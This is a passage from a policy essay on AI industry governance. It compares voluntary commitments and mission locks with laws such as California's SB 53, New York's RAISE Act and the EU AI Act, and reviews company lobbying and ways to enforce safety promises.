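INPO is now having trouble with newcomers. Camacho reports that only one of the nine companies in a federal program for new reactors had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Nieh has defended plans for fewer government inspections by pointing to the industry's own safety culture. Treating a private regulator as a substitute is dangerous because its success becomes a reason to weaken the public regulator that helped it succeed. Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reported that the BP spill commission wanted the oil industry to police itself too, but only as "an important supplement to government oversight."

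### AI rules in 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is closer to Responsible Care than to INPO. President Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with six technology companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. But it is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It also resembles the shallow commitments that Malhotra and colleagues tested. Those commitments had the most effect when every company in an industry joined, whereas only six companies signed the accord.

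Several laws go further.

| Law | Main duties for the largest developers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a plan for catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar, with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
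| European Union's AI Act, with enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | Test the most capable models, reduce their risks, and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American penalties are tiny for these companies. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Europe's penalties are more serious. A fine of 3% of the $33.2 billion that Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion. The European Commission can also demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order a company to withdraw it.

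None of these laws requires a company to get permission before it releases a model. Regulators can punish a company or, in Europe, remove its model from the market, but the company still makes the initial decision to release it. Its internal governance therefore matters at launch even where the law is fairly strict.

A mission lock does not reduce a company's duties under the laws. They apply to companies mainly on the basis of the computing power used to train a model and, in the American laws, revenue, so Anthropic has the same duties as Meta. SB 53 and Europe's voluntary code of practice do include provisions on internal governance, but a conventional corporation can meet them. SB 53 requires companies to describe the internal governance that will ensure they follow their plans, and the code asks them to give a board committee or another independent body oversight of the worst risks.

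Regulators should not inspect a company less often because it is a public benefit corporation or because its charter mentions humanity. If they did, developers would adopt the form, since it costs little and forbids almost nothing. Regulators would also have to notice when a company gave up its status, and few people noticed when xAI did. A regulator can reasonably inspect a company less often if the company's overseers have repeatedly caught problems.

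### Which rules did the companies want?

In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for the most expensive models and let the state sue developers. If mission locks made companies put the public first, the two should have supported similar laws. OpenAI opposed the bill, saying regulation should come from the federal government. Anthropic first asked lawmakers to limit the state's power to act before a disaster. After lawmakers weakened the bill, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

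Google and Meta, which have no mission lock, also opposed the bill. Elon Musk supported it, although xAI had by then given up its status as a public benefit corporation. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

The two companies differed again over SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed Europe's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The proposal would have let a voluntary commitment replace a legal duty.

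Their political spending has followed the same pattern. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Brockman gave the money personally, not on OpenAI's behalf. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI safety rules.

Corporate structure predicts lobbying poorly, and the beliefs of the people in charge seem to explain more. Anthropic's record is still some evidence against the charge that its governance exists to prevent regulation, since a company with that aim would not normally pay for campaigns in favor of regulation. The evidence would be stronger if the laws were expensive for Anthropic, but SB 53 mostly requires things it was already doing, and the company argued for limits on a tougher bill a year earlier.

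OpenAI has since moved toward regulation, calling for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported on September 9, 2026. It did so after the Hugging Face attack, when a new law probably looked more likely. A national law could add to the states' rules or override them with weaker ones, so the company's position is hard to judge without knowing which provisions it would accept.

### Letting the state enforce a private promise

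A government can also let a company use its expertise to write its own commitments, and then enforce them. Under SB 53, for example, a large developer that breaks its own published safety plan can face a penalty.

A company that might be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. Promising to test for dangerous capabilities carries much less legal risk than promising not to release a model that fails the test. SB 53 also lets a company weaken its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A legislature could fix much of this by setting minimum standards and making companies wait several months before a weaker plan takes effect.

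Attorneys general can enforce a mission more broadly when a charity controls the company. Two of them used that power to preserve nonprofit control at OpenAI, but they had it only because OpenAI began as a charity. Britain offers a similar protection for businesses that were never charities. Parliament created the community interest company for social enterprises, and a company of this kind must serve the community and limit its dividends. A public regulator can investigate it, sue in its name, and in serious cases appoint or remove its directors. Most of these companies are small, and a regulator would need many more technical experts to oversee an AI developer. But the British system shows that a government can enforce a company's mission without owning the company.

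California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have given private bodies a larger role in regulation. The attorney general would have licensed independent organizations to certify AI developers, and a certified company could have used its certificate as a legal defense if its model injured someone. Licensed inspectors could bring some of INPO's expertise to AI. But a developer that can choose its certifier will be tempted to choose a lenient one, and the legal defense would leave victims to bear the loss when the certifier made a mistake. By contrast, INPO's members get no immunity from a good assessment, and a bad one raises their costs.

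The people at risk could also enforce a company's mission themselves. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue over a public benefit corporation's balancing duty, but the model law that many other states follow lets a company's charter give that right to others. An AI developer in one of those states could give it to a patients' group or a public health organization. Few companies would volunteer to do this, so a legislature that wanted it would probably have to require it.

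American environmental law shows how such a right could work. Under the Clean Air Act, private citizens can sue a company that violates an emissions limit, but they must first give 60 days' notice, and they generally cannot sue if the government is already pursuing the case in court. These conditions limit duplicate lawsuits. Sixty days would be too long to wait if a company planned to release a model next week, so an AI law would need an exception for emergencies.

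Citizens would also need a definite standard to enforce. Smokestack emissions have numerical limits, so a judge can tell whether a company has exceeded them. A judge asked whether a launch "benefits humanity" would have little basis for deciding and would probably defer to the directors. A right to sue would be much more useful if it covered specific duties, such as completing a promised test or sending the results to the safety committee before launch. Federal courts normally require a concrete injury, so they might still dismiss suits by people who could show only a small added risk of dying. State courts can be less strict, so a state law may be the better place to start.
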